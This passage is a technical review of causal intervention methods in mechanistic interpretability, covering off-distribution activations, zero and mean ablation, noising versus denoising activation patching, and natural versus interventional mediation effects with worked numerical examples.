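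Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied how often interventions produce activations outside the natural distribution, and when this matters. They show that this can happen even when each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another can produce a point outside the disc, as far as √2·r from its centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes rule this out. Setting a single neuron to a constant carries a similar risk if the neuron's activity normally rises and falls with that of its neighbours.

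Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in the activations encode a variable and swaps the values along them between prompts. The samples were 100 contexts at four token positions for mean-difference patching, 2,000 vectors for the autoencoder and 1,000 for DAS. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the average distance points must move to turn one cloud into another. For all three methods, the distance between natural and altered activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural ones. They add that this divergence does not make the methods invalid.

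They did not test zero or mean ablation, but the result on their measure is predictable. A constant replaces all of a component's values with a single point, so the distance is positive for any component that varies, even if the constant is the component's most common value. Divergence alone is therefore not very informative for constants, and what matters is whether it is harmful.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, for example because the next weight matrix maps the added vector to zero. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but influences the output after the intervention. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

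Their example of a hidden pathway is a circuit with four inputs and three ReLU units. The circuit sums the units' outputs and assigns class A if the sum is positive. Class A has two natural inputs, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). One activates only the first unit and gives a sum of 0.25, and the other activates only the second and gives 0.5. The two natural inputs of class B give a sum of 0, and the third unit is inactive on all four natural inputs. Adding the difference between the class means to the class B inputs makes the circuit classify both as class A. But in one case, the entire sum of 0.5 comes from the third unit. A researcher who looked only at the classification would think that the intervention had reproduced the ordinary class A mechanism.

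The same circuit also shows how mean ablation can fail. The average of the two class A inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), brings each of the three units exactly to its threshold. All three therefore output zero, the sum is 0, and the circuit no longer answers class A, even though every input in the mean belongs to class A. As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues consider projecting the altered activation onto the convex hull of the natural ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This cannot detect a problem with a mean, because a mean always lies inside the hull. Checking which ReLU units are active would work here, because each natural class A input activates a unit and their average activates none.

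An unnatural value can also leave the answer unchanged on the prompts a researcher tests. In an extended version of the circuit with a context variable, the altered activation still gave class A when the variable was below 0.75, but gave a third class above that. Without the intervention, no value below 1 produced the third class. An ablation that has no effect on the answer for one prompt template may therefore disrupt it for another.

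To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training of DAS that pulls altered activations towards averages of natural activations with the same variable values. In a small synthetic network, training on this term instead of the usual behavioural objective lowered the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. The intervention produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time under either objective. Across 30 training runs, those with more divergence did worse on classes they had not been trained on, and divergence explained 73% of the variance. This is evidence that divergence can matter, although it comes from a toy setting and a learned intervention. Zero and mean ablation are not learned, unlike Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which chooses the constant that distorts the output least.

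Makelov and colleagues constructed a concrete example of a hidden pathway in 2023, but Wu and colleagues disputed how often such pathways arise in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, approached the question by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The planted units were inactive on every benchmark prompt. Whenever an intervention produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen switched these units off to see whether the answer had depended on them.

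Across about 1.4 million interventions, distance from the natural activations was a poor guide to whether an intervention did harm. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying answers that came through a planted pathway. The interventions that produced those answers were, if anything, closer to the natural activations. A constant's distance from the usual values is therefore weak evidence about whether it does harm.

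Liu and Chen had more success with a test that restricted each downstream neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test identified the wrong mechanism well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. It was much less reliable in the larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unnatural.

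In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, a form of DAS that excluded the genuine causal directions relied on such neurons in about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement. These rates do not carry over to zero or mean ablation, which Liu and Chen did not test. The typical error would also differ, because in patching a hidden pathway can produce a false success, whereas in ablation a disruption can produce a drop unrelated to the component's normal role. The portion eliminated excludes such damage only if the damage is equally large on both prompts.

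### Zero and mean ablation as doses

The same constant can be a small change for one prompt pair and a large one for another. Ahmad and colleagues express this with a "dose". Let c be the midpoint between the component's two values in a pair, M(x) and M(x'). The dose of a constant v on prompt x is

λ(v) = 2(c − v) / (M(x') − M(x)).

The component's own value on x has a dose of +1, its value on x' has a dose of −1, and the midpoint has a dose of 0. In the running model, the constants from the first table have these doses on the clean prompts:

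| Constant | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −5 |
| Corrupted mean (1) | 0 | −3 |
| Clean mean (2.5) | 1.5 | 0 |

Zero ablation gives the head its corrupted value in the first pair but moves it far past that value in the second. Exchanging x and x' reverses the sign of the denominator, so a constant with dose λ on the clean prompt has dose −λ on the corrupted one. In the first pair, zero has a dose of −1 on the clean prompt and +1 on the corrupted prompt, where it changes nothing.

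Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that standard ablations give the core neurons in their true-or-false task. Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, which they found to be rare for neurons that specialize in the task. For mean ablation, the average dose is 2q − 1, where q is the fraction of reference prompts in the same class as the prompt under test. A balanced reference set gives an average dose of 0, and a set containing only that class gives +1, which on average changes nothing. Even with a balanced set, the doses for individual pairs were as large as 5.1 in absolute value, because the formula divides by the difference between M(x') and M(x), which is small in some pairs.

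The dose measures how far a constant lies from the two values in one pair, relative to the gap between them. Ahmad and colleagues call doses between −1 and +1 "on-manifold", but a constant with a dose outside this range can still be an ordinary value for other prompts. For example, zero has a dose of −5 in the second pair, but it is exactly the head's value on the corrupted prompt of the first pair.

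They used the dose to study how later parts of the network respond to ablation. For each downstream direction r, such as a neuron that reads the core's output, they set the core to a chosen dose and then replaced r's value with the one it takes on the partner prompt, where the core had the same dose relative to that prompt. The resulting fall in the verdict score is r's contribution at that dose. Within the window, the contributions followed

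E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r is the part that does not depend on the core and γ_r is a fixed slope. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an intercept of about −1.8 and a slope of about −1.2. It works against the correct verdict by about 2.9 logits when the core is intact, and by about 1.8 when the core is at the midpoint.

A single ablation would show only that this neuron's opposition had weakened, which could look like self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair is of this kind. The neuron was already opposing the core before the ablation, and its opposition shrinks in proportion to the signal that the ablation removes. The size of an ablation drop therefore depends partly on the dose that each constant produces. A constant can remove the part of a direction's contribution that depends on the core's class signal, but under the straight-line law it cannot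 reverse that part, because a reversal requires different core values on the two prompts.

Of the 81 downstream directions they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning the direction counteracts the core, and positive in 16. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads downstream of the core also followed the law, all with negative slopes. For the 81 directions, the criterion tests only whether the slope differs from zero, not whether the relationship is linear. The evidence for linearity comes from doses of ±½, which they ran after fitting lines to the results at +1, 0 and −1. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model.

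The same data also show some curvature. Interpolating between the two nearest measured doses gave about a quarter of the line's precision-weighted squared error, and fitting a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues therefore claim only that a line is a good first approximation within the window. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions continue to follow their line.

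Zero and mean ablation often fall outside the window, so the law does not predict their effects. Inside the window, the law describes only the contribution of one downstream direction on one task, a true-or-false judgment read at a single token. It does not describe the network's whole score, so it cannot be used to convert a zero-ablation drop into a mean-ablation drop, or CDE(0) into CDE(1). To find how the controlled direct effect changes between two constants, a researcher has to run the network at the constants in between.

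## Replacing a component with its value on a paired input

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value it has on another input. If that input is x', the corrupted prompt paired with x, the run produces Y(x, M(x')), which is the score the network would give on x if the component had the value it would take on x'. Pearl calls such an expression a nested counterfactual because it contains one hypothetical inside another.

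*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts three forward passes for such an experiment: two undisturbed runs and one patched run. Noising puts the corrupted value into the clean run. Denoising puts the clean value into the corrupted run, which gives Y(x', M(x)). The same two undisturbed runs can be used for both directions and every component, so each further patched score requires only one more pass.

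### Two effects from one patched run

In the running model, the four possible runs give these scores:

| Run | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Y(x) | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Noising, Y(x, M(x')) | 2 | 20 | 11 |
| Denoising, Y(x', M(x)) | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Corrupted, Y(x') | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The noising run gives two effects, depending on which undisturbed run the researcher compares it with. Subtracting the corrupted score from the noising score gives the natural direct effect, 11 − 3 = 8, the part of the total effect that remains when the head keeps its corrupted value. Subtracting the noising score from the clean score gives the total indirect effect, 25 − 11 = 14, the part that is lost. The two always add up to the total effect, here 22.

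Denoising also gives two effects. The denoised score's distance from the corrupted score is the pure indirect effect, 7.5 − 3 = 4.5, and its distance from the clean score is the total direct effect, 25 − 7.5 = 17.5. These also add up to 22.

The NDE from the noising run and the PIE from the denoising run add up to 12.5, which is 9.5 less than the total effect. The NDE measures the effect of changing B while the head stays at its corrupted value, and the PIE measures the effect of changing the head while B stays at its corrupted value. The missing 9.5 is the interaction between the head and its bypass (everything that carries the input's effect around the head), which is the extra score that appears only when both change. In this model, the interaction equals the change in B times the change in M², which is 1 × 4 = 4 for the first pair and 3 × 5 = 15 for the second, or 9.5 on average. The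 TIE includes the interaction but the PIE does not, so the head's share of the total effect is 64% by noising and 20% by denoising.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the same decomposition as TE = PIE + PDE + INT, where PDE is the natural direct effect and INT is the interaction. They follow the later usage in which "natural indirect effect" means TIE, and describe PIE as the effect that runs purely through the component. But "pure" depends on the choice of baseline, since swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns each indirect effect into the other with its sign reversed. The choice is obvious when one prompt clearly lacks the feature under study. For two ordinary prompts with opposite answers it is arbitrary, so there is no more reason to treat one indirect effect as the head's own contribution than the other.

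### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, interpret noising as a test of whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and use logic gates to explain why.

Suppose two components, A and B, are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted one, and the score is 1 when the gate they feed is on and 0 when it is off. With an AND gate, switching A off in the clean run lowers the score to 0, but switching A on in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still off. With an OR gate, switching A off in the clean run has no effect because B is still on, but switching A on in the corrupted run raises the score to 1.

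| Score | TIE of A (noising) | PIE of A (denoising) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (A + B) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In Pearl's example, the drug and aspirin act like the inputs to an AND gate, since the patient recovers only with both. An attention head and its backup are closer to an OR gate, because the backup takes over when the other head fails.

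Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the third row, which they call an ADDER gate. They argue that both noising and denoising recover all the inputs of an ADDER gate, but only noising recovers all the inputs of an AND gate, and only denoising recovers all the inputs of an OR gate. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they miss redundant parts. The paper proposes running both and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

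This sorting depends on the threshold an effect must reach to count as found, and Chen and colleagues warn that ADDER gates are misclassified when one search is stricter than the other. In the running model, the head's indirect effects are 14 and 4.5, so a threshold of 10 makes it part of an AND gate and a threshold of 3 makes it part of an ADDER. The two effects and their difference describe the head better than either label.

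The word "sufficient" can also mislead, because a component's clean value already reflects the computation upstream of it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, even though the neuron needs the head's output to compute its clean value. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover the answer, because "Peace" is still missing.

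With noising, the researcher detects the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, and each has a TIE equal to the total effect. The natural effects of different components therefore overlap and cannot be added up as shares. NDE and TIE sum to the total effect only when both are measured for the same component, or for the same set of components that the researcher patches at the same time.

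### Agreement between noising and denoising

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how much the direction of patching matters in trained networks. They scored every attention head in both directions, averaged the scores over prompt pairs, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Network | Rank correlation |
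|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | Start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

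The Greater-Than task gives the network a sentence saying that an event lasted from, for example, 1745 to 17__, and the network should complete the second year with a number above 45.

Their explanation is that the rankings agree when the two prompts are close. They prove that for a smooth network

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in what bypasses it, and H̄ is the curvature of the score (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the region between the four runs. Close prompts make both changes small and their product smaller still. If the score is linear in that region, the curvature is zero and the interaction vanishes at any distance.

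For agreement between the rankings, the change in the bypass matters most. When only δ_M shrinks, TIE and PIE shrink along with the interaction, so the gap between them remains about as large relative to the effects themselves. The running model shows this exactly:

TIE = B(x) [M(x)² − M(x')²],

PIE = B(x') [M(x)² − M(x')²].

The ratio of the two effects is B(x)/B(x'), which is 2 in the first pair and 4 in the second, regardless of what the head does. If B were the same on both prompts, noising and denoising would give the same effect.

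Closeness may not be the whole explanation, because averaging can also produce agreement. Take a pair of ordinary prompts with opposite answers, and let the score be the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the other answer. Exchanging the roles of the two prompts reverses the sign of the score, so the PIE of the exchanged pair is

[−Y(x, M(x'))] − [−Y(x)] = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')),

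which is the TIE of the original pair. If a data set contains every pair in both orders, the average TIE and the average PIE are therefore equal for every head, however strong the interaction is on individual prompts. The interactions have opposite signs in the two orders and cancel.

Swapping names and changing between singular and plural both allow this exchange, but using three unrelated names does not, and neither does Greater-Than, where the corrupted year always ends in 01. The correlation for Greater-Than is 0.513, even though its corruption changes only two digits, about as small an edit as turning a singular into a plural. A high correlation on a symmetric data set could therefore come from cancellation or from small interactions. Averaging the absolute value of the interaction over pairs would distinguish the two.

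Vaidvanathan and colleagues also tested transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights. Researchers use these transformers to check whether a method recovers a known circuit. In 99 of the 129 programs tested, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. A method that ignores the difference between noising and denoising can therefore pass this kind of test and still misrank the heads of a trained network.

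### Five heads in GPT-2 small

The disagreement is clearest in single heads. These averages are over 1,000 indirect-object pairs in which the corrupted prompt has the same template but three unrelated names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | TIE (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
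| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

A researcher who used only denoising would rank L9H9 first and dismiss L8H6. With noising, L8H6 ranks first, and L9H6 appears to be one of the most harmful heads in the network.

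The roles of the heads and the choice of prompts explain much of this. L8H6 is an S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Suppose the clean answer is "John", and the score is John's logit minus Mary's. Neither name occurs in a corrupted prompt about Anna, Peter and Susan, so the name movers have no "John" to copy, and better steering can do little to raise the score. The same limit applies to L5H5, which helps to detect the repetition and affects the answer through the S-inhibition heads. The output of L9H9, by contrast, already contains "John", so writing it into the corrupted run raises John's logit directly.

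The situation is reversed on the clean prompt. Replacing L8H6's output lowers the score by 1.214, because the head no longer steers the name movers. Replacing L9H9's output lowers it by only 0.294, which suggests that later heads make up for most of the loss. One of the heads that changes is L10H7, which writes against the correct name. Replacing its output normally raises the score by 1.249, but lowers it by 0.27 once all three name movers have their corrupted values. Replacing the name movers therefore lowers the score less than it otherwise would, because L10H7, the main head that counteracts them, stops doing so.

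A negative interaction alone does not show that a head is a backup, even though it suggests redundancy. L10H10 behaves like a name mover and has an interaction of −0.368, but patching all three name movers changes its noising effect by only −0.015, so it does not compensate for them. The interaction measures how a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, and many arrangements of heads can produce the same sign. Identifying the other heads involved requires patching several at once, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues also do for whole circuits.

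PIE also varies widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, its standard deviation across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. The confidence intervals are narrow because they measure uncertainty in the mean, which is small with 1,000 pairs, rather than the spread of effects on single prompts.

### The corrupted prompt as part of the question

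A natural effect is always an effect of changing x' into x, so a component can have an indirect effect only if that change alters its output. Heimersheim and Nanda list corrupted versions of the indirect-object prompt according to what each one traces. For the clean sentence in which Mary and John went to the store and Mary gave the apple away, some of the options are:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
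|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Which name is correct, and its position |
| John, Mary, John | Which name is correct, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Susan | Whether a name repeats |
| Anna, Peter, Susan | Every name, and whether one repeats |

A head that signals only that the repeated name is the first one in the sentence has the same output on the clean prompt and the second corrupted prompt, so both of its indirect effects are exactly zero and the NDE equals the total effect. Against the third corrupted prompt, in which nothing repeats, the same head can have a large indirect effect. Both results are valid because each measures how the head mediates a different change to the prompt.

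In the running model's first pair, noising gives the head an indirect effect of 8, out of a total effect of 9. If the corrupted prompt instead left M at 2 and only lowered B to 1, its score would be 5, the total effect would be 5, and the head's indirect effect would be 0. Only the corrupted prompt differs between the two cases.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this dependence in GPT-2 small. With three unrelated names, L5H5 has the second-highest TIE of all heads. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads, including L5H5, is in the top 26, because a name repeats in both prompts and these heads have little change in repetition to transmit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses the third kind of corruption in the table, which replaces only the repeated name. This removes the repetition but keeps both candidate answers in the prompt, so denoising a steering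 head should be more likely to change the score than with three unrelated names.

Because of this dependence, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the counterfactual partner of every prompt in advance and holds that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration, since they show what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend a wide distribution of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly uses. Patching in either direction will miss a component that handles a property common to both prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal the components that make the network answer with a country.

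Different corruptions can still lead to similar conclusions. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used four kinds of corrupted sequence to search for the circuit that detects repeated segments in ESM-3, a language model for proteins. The choice of corruption affected the circuit's compactness more than its underlying mechanism. This is compatible with the indirect-object results if all four corruptions disrupt the same feature, the repeat.

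*CircuitSteer* (2026) uses a related method that selects features by contrasting target prompts with a second set of prompts, then steers the model with those features. For toxic text, using unrelated web text as the second set changed almost all the connections in the circuit (the overlap fell to 0.07), but the steering vectors and their effects remained similar. For sycophancy, where the target prompts are multiple-choice questions, using ordinary text made the method fail completely because the difference in format hid the difference in behaviour. A badly matched patching pair carries the same risk, because its total effect includes the effect of the format change.

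### Prompts without a suitable pair

Patching at a given position, like averaging at one, works only if the position has the same role in both prompts. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which studies how a model learns a task from examples in the prompt, therefore keeps the number of tokens the same in every example input and output. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement with a "dataset schema", which marks spans of tokens with similar meanings across prompts of different lengths. Researchers can then refer to the span containing the subject, for example, instead of the fifth token.

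Two inputs of equal length can still make an uninformative pair. For arithmetic, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) pairs each sum with an unrelated sum of the same form and length. Y(x, M(x')) is well defined for such a pair, but the operands and the answer all change together, so an indirect effect cannot show which of them a head carries. Changing one operand at a time would show this.

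Some data sets come with ready-made pairs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score the quality of answers, uses the preferred answer to a question as the clean input and the rejected answer as the corrupted input. The two answers usually differ in length, and may differ in tone and content as well as in quality. The natural effects then describe the whole difference between the two texts, regardless of why people preferred one.

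For other behaviours, it is hard to choose a corrupted prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that researchers have mostly worked on toy tasks where pairs are easy to construct, and that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to find for some tasks, especially for general behaviours. For example, a network's ability to predict ordinary prose does not depend on one feature that an editor could remove without changing the rest of the text. Even where pairs exist, Li and Janson regard the choice of what to remove as subjective.

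Another objection is that M(x') still carries information about x, because the two prompts share most of their words. Patching in M(x') therefore does not show how well the network could perform with no information from the component. For measuring mediation, the shared information is an advantage, because a natural effect should change only the feature that distinguishes x from x'. The shared words also reduce the risk that the patched value contradicts the rest of the clean run. Some risk remains because, although M(x') is an ordinary value on its own, there may be no single input that produces it together with the other activations of x.

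Without a pair, a researcher must use a constant or a value from some other input, and *reward-lens* offers zero ablation for this case. Li and Janson compared several substitutes with paired ablation on the indirect-object task, where pairs are available. They measured how far each ablation moved the network's predictions from those of the intact network, and ranked the attention heads and MLPs by the result. The rank correlation with paired ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for the constant that best preserves the predictions. Ablating with this constant still does not measure a natural effect, and no one can check how well it agrees with paired ablation on tasks without pairs.

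## Replacing a component with draws from other inputs

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its value on another input, the donor, which the researcher picks at random. The replacement is always a value that the component produces, which is often not true of zero or a mean. The method also works on data sets without matched pairs. But the donor is unrelated to the prompt that receives its value, so the run does not produce Y(x, M(x')) and the drop is not a natural effect. The closest estimands are the randomized interventional analogues, in which the component takes a random draw G(x) from its values on clean prompts or G(x') from its values on corrupted ones.

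### The direct effect under random draws

In the running model the head outputs 0 on one corrupted prompt and 2 on the other, so G(x') is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Writing each value into each clean prompt gives four scores:

| Clean prompt | Head at 0 | Head at 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (B = 2) | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 (B = 4) | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Mean | 3 | 15 | 9 |

So E[Y(x, G(x'))] is 9. On the corrupted prompts, B is always 1 and the same draws give scores of 1 and 5, so E[Y(x', G(x'))] is 3. The interventional direct effect NDE^R is the difference, 6.

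Averaging controlled direct effects gives the same number. CDE(0) is 2 and CDE(2) is 10, and the draws weight them equally, so the average is 6. Miles credits this interpretation to a 2008 paper by van der Laan and Petersen. Under it, resample ablation averages CDE(m) over the drawn values of m, while zero and mean ablation evaluate CDE(m) at a single value.

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, a paper first presented in 2006, define the whole family at once. Their "standardized direct effect" is the effect of changing the exposure while the mediator comes from a distribution that the investigator chooses and keeps the same in both conditions. The name comes from mortality statistics, where one compares the death rates of two towns by applying a common age distribution to both. A distribution that puts all its weight on one value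 gives a controlled direct effect. For the head in the running model, some of the choices are:

| Distribution of the head's output | Standardized direct effect |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2 |
| Always 1, the corrupted mean | 4 |
| Draws from the corrupted prompts | 6 |
| Draws from all four prompts | 10.5 |
| Draws from the clean prompts | 15 |

Donors can also be unrelated text, such as random web pages. If the researcher runs both prompts, the result is still a standardized direct effect. But it is not an interventional analogue, because the draws come from neither of the two input conditions being compared.

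### Two parts of the reported drop

Few ablation studies run the corrupted prompts as well. The usual score is the intact clean score minus the resampled one, here 25 − 9 = 16. To find out what it contains, we need one more quantity, the score on clean prompts when the head takes draws from *clean* prompts. These draws are 2 or 3, so 1 + G(x)² averages 7.5, and E[Y(x, G(x))] is 3 × 7.5 = 22.5. The drop then splits in two:

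E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x, G(x'))]

= {E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x, G(x))]} + {E[Y(x, G(x))] − E[Y(x, G(x'))]}

= 2.5 + 13.5.

The 13.5 is the interventional indirect effect NIE^R, the effect of switching the head from clean draws to corrupted ones. The 2.5 comes from two runs that use only clean inputs and clean head values, and differ only in whether each head value stays with its own prompt. Random draws break the pairing of the larger M with the larger B.

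The drop is therefore a hybrid, which statisticians call the "organic" indirect effect. *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) describes a decomposition that Lok proposed in 2016, in which this effect is E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x, G(x'))], exactly the resample-ablation drop. The matching direct effect is E[Y(x, G(x'))] − E[Y(x')] = 9 − 3 = 6, and the two add up to the ordinary total effect of 22, while NDE^R and NIE^R add up to only 19.5.

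If the donors are also clean prompts, as when a programmer shuffles activations within a clean batch, only the 2.5 remains. This drop is neither a direct nor an indirect effect of the input, because the input condition never changes from clean to corrupted. The drop can also be zero for a component with a large effect. For example, a head that outputs 3 on every clean prompt and 0 on every corrupted one might account for the whole total effect, yet shuffling its values among clean prompts changes nothing.

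The opposite can happen in indirect object identification. Suppose an idealized name mover only copies the correct name, and the data set uses random names. With a clean donor, its output favours a name from another prompt, say "Susan". With a corrupted donor containing three unrelated names, it favours another irrelevant name or none. Neither output favours John over Mary, so NIE^R should be close to zero, and the whole drop comes from breaking the link between the head and its prompt. A large drop correctly indicates that the answer depends on this head, but almost none of that drop is an interventional indirect effect.

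### The gaps to mean and paired ablation

Three ablations of the same head, all using corrupted prompts, lower the clean score by different amounts. Mean ablation lowers it by 19, to 6; resample ablation by 16, to 9; and paired ablation by 14, to 11.

The gap of 3 between mean and resample ablation comes from the curvature of the score. For either clean prompt, the score at the average draw is B(1 + 1²) = 2B, but the average of the scores at 0 and 2 is (B + 5B)/2 = 3B. The difference is B times the variance of the draws. The variance is 1 and B averages 3, so the average gap is 3. For a general smooth score, the gap is approximately half the curvature times the variance. Where the score curves upward, as here, resampling leaves a higher score than the mean does and so produces a smaller drop. Where it curves downward, as a probability does near 1, resampling produces the larger drop. If the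 score is a straight-line function of the component's output on every prompt, the two methods give the same result on average, and the extra runs for resampling have no benefit.

The gap of 2 between resample and paired ablation comes from covariance across prompts. Paired ablation uses only two of the four cells in the table of scores, 2 and 20, because the first clean prompt always receives 0 and the second always receives 2. The larger replacement thus goes to the prompt with the larger B. In this model the gap is the covariance of B(x) and M(x')²:

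(2 × 0 + 4 × 4)/2 − 3 × 2 = 8 − 6 = 2.

Yu and colleagues derive a formula that holds for any score. In the present notation it is

TIE − resample drop = −Σ_m Cov[1(M(x') = m), Y(x, m)],

where the indicator 1(M(x') = m) is 1 for pairs whose corrupted head value is m and 0 for the rest. Each term measures whether the prompts that would naturally receive the value m are also the ones that score high with it. For m = 0 the covariance is −0.5 and for m = 2 it is 2.5. They sum to 2, and TIE minus the drop is 14 − 16 = −2.

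Similar formulas give the gaps between natural and interventional effects:

| Effect | Natural | Interventional | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Indirect | 14 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 22 | 19.5 | 2.5 |

When the mediator has only two values, the gap for the indirect effect is the covariance between how much the treatment changes a person's mediator and how much the mediator changes that person's outcome under treatment. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave housing vouchers to families in poor neighbourhoods. Families that are better at using a voucher to reach a better neighbourhood may also benefit more from living there. Natural effects include this association, which random draws remove. A network has an analogous association if later layers use a head most on the same prompts where the head responds most to the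 input.

The formulas follow from the definitions alone, so they apply to networks unchanged. The size of the gaps in practice is less clear. For the voucher study, Yu and colleagues estimate a total effect on mental health of 0.084 and an interventional total effect of 0.002, which would mean that randomly assigning neighbourhoods and moves removes nearly all of the effect. However, they call the estimates purely illustrative, and their table gives an estimated difference of 0.083 with a confidence interval of 0.069 to 0.072, which does not contain the estimate.

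### An indirect effect where nothing is mediated

The gaps above are modest. Miles's objection to interventional indirect effects is that they can be nonzero when no individual has an indirect effect at all. Suppose a score rises in proportion to a head's output, at a rate that differs between prompt pairs:

| Pair | Head on the corrupted prompt | Head on the clean prompt | Score per unit of head output |
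|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The input changes the head only in the first pair, and later layers read the head only in the second. None of the input's effect passes through the head in either pair, so the natural indirect effect is 0. NIE^R instead uses random draws of the head's value. Clean draws average 0.5, corrupted draws are always 0, and the rate averages 5, so NIE^R is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. It isn't 0 because a random draw can put the first pair's clean head value into the second pair, where later layers read it.

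Miles requires a measure of mediation to be zero whenever his "sharp null" holds, meaning that exchanging M(x) and M(x') changes no individual's outcome, whichever input that individual has. The natural indirect effect meets this requirement because it is an average of individual effects that are all zero. He proves that NIE^R does not meet it without further assumptions. In his counterexample with a yes-or-no outcome, NIE^R can be arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25 when nothing is mediated. Under a stricter "sharper" null, for each individual either the mediator does not respond to the exposure or the outcome does not respond to the mediator at any value. NIE^R can be nonzero under this null too, as the table shows.

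The reported drop is correctly 0 here, because the corrupted draws are all 0 and writing 0 into either clean prompt leaves its score unchanged. The broken link contributes −2.5 to the drop, which cancels the 2.5 of NIE^R. But the drop is wrong if the head outputs 1 on both prompts of a pair where the rate is 10, and 0 on both prompts of a pair where the rate is 0. Corrupting the prompt then never changes the head's output, so the head mediates nothing. NIE^R is 0 because clean and corrupted draws have the same distribution, while the drop is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. So neither score can establish by itself that a head mediates anything.

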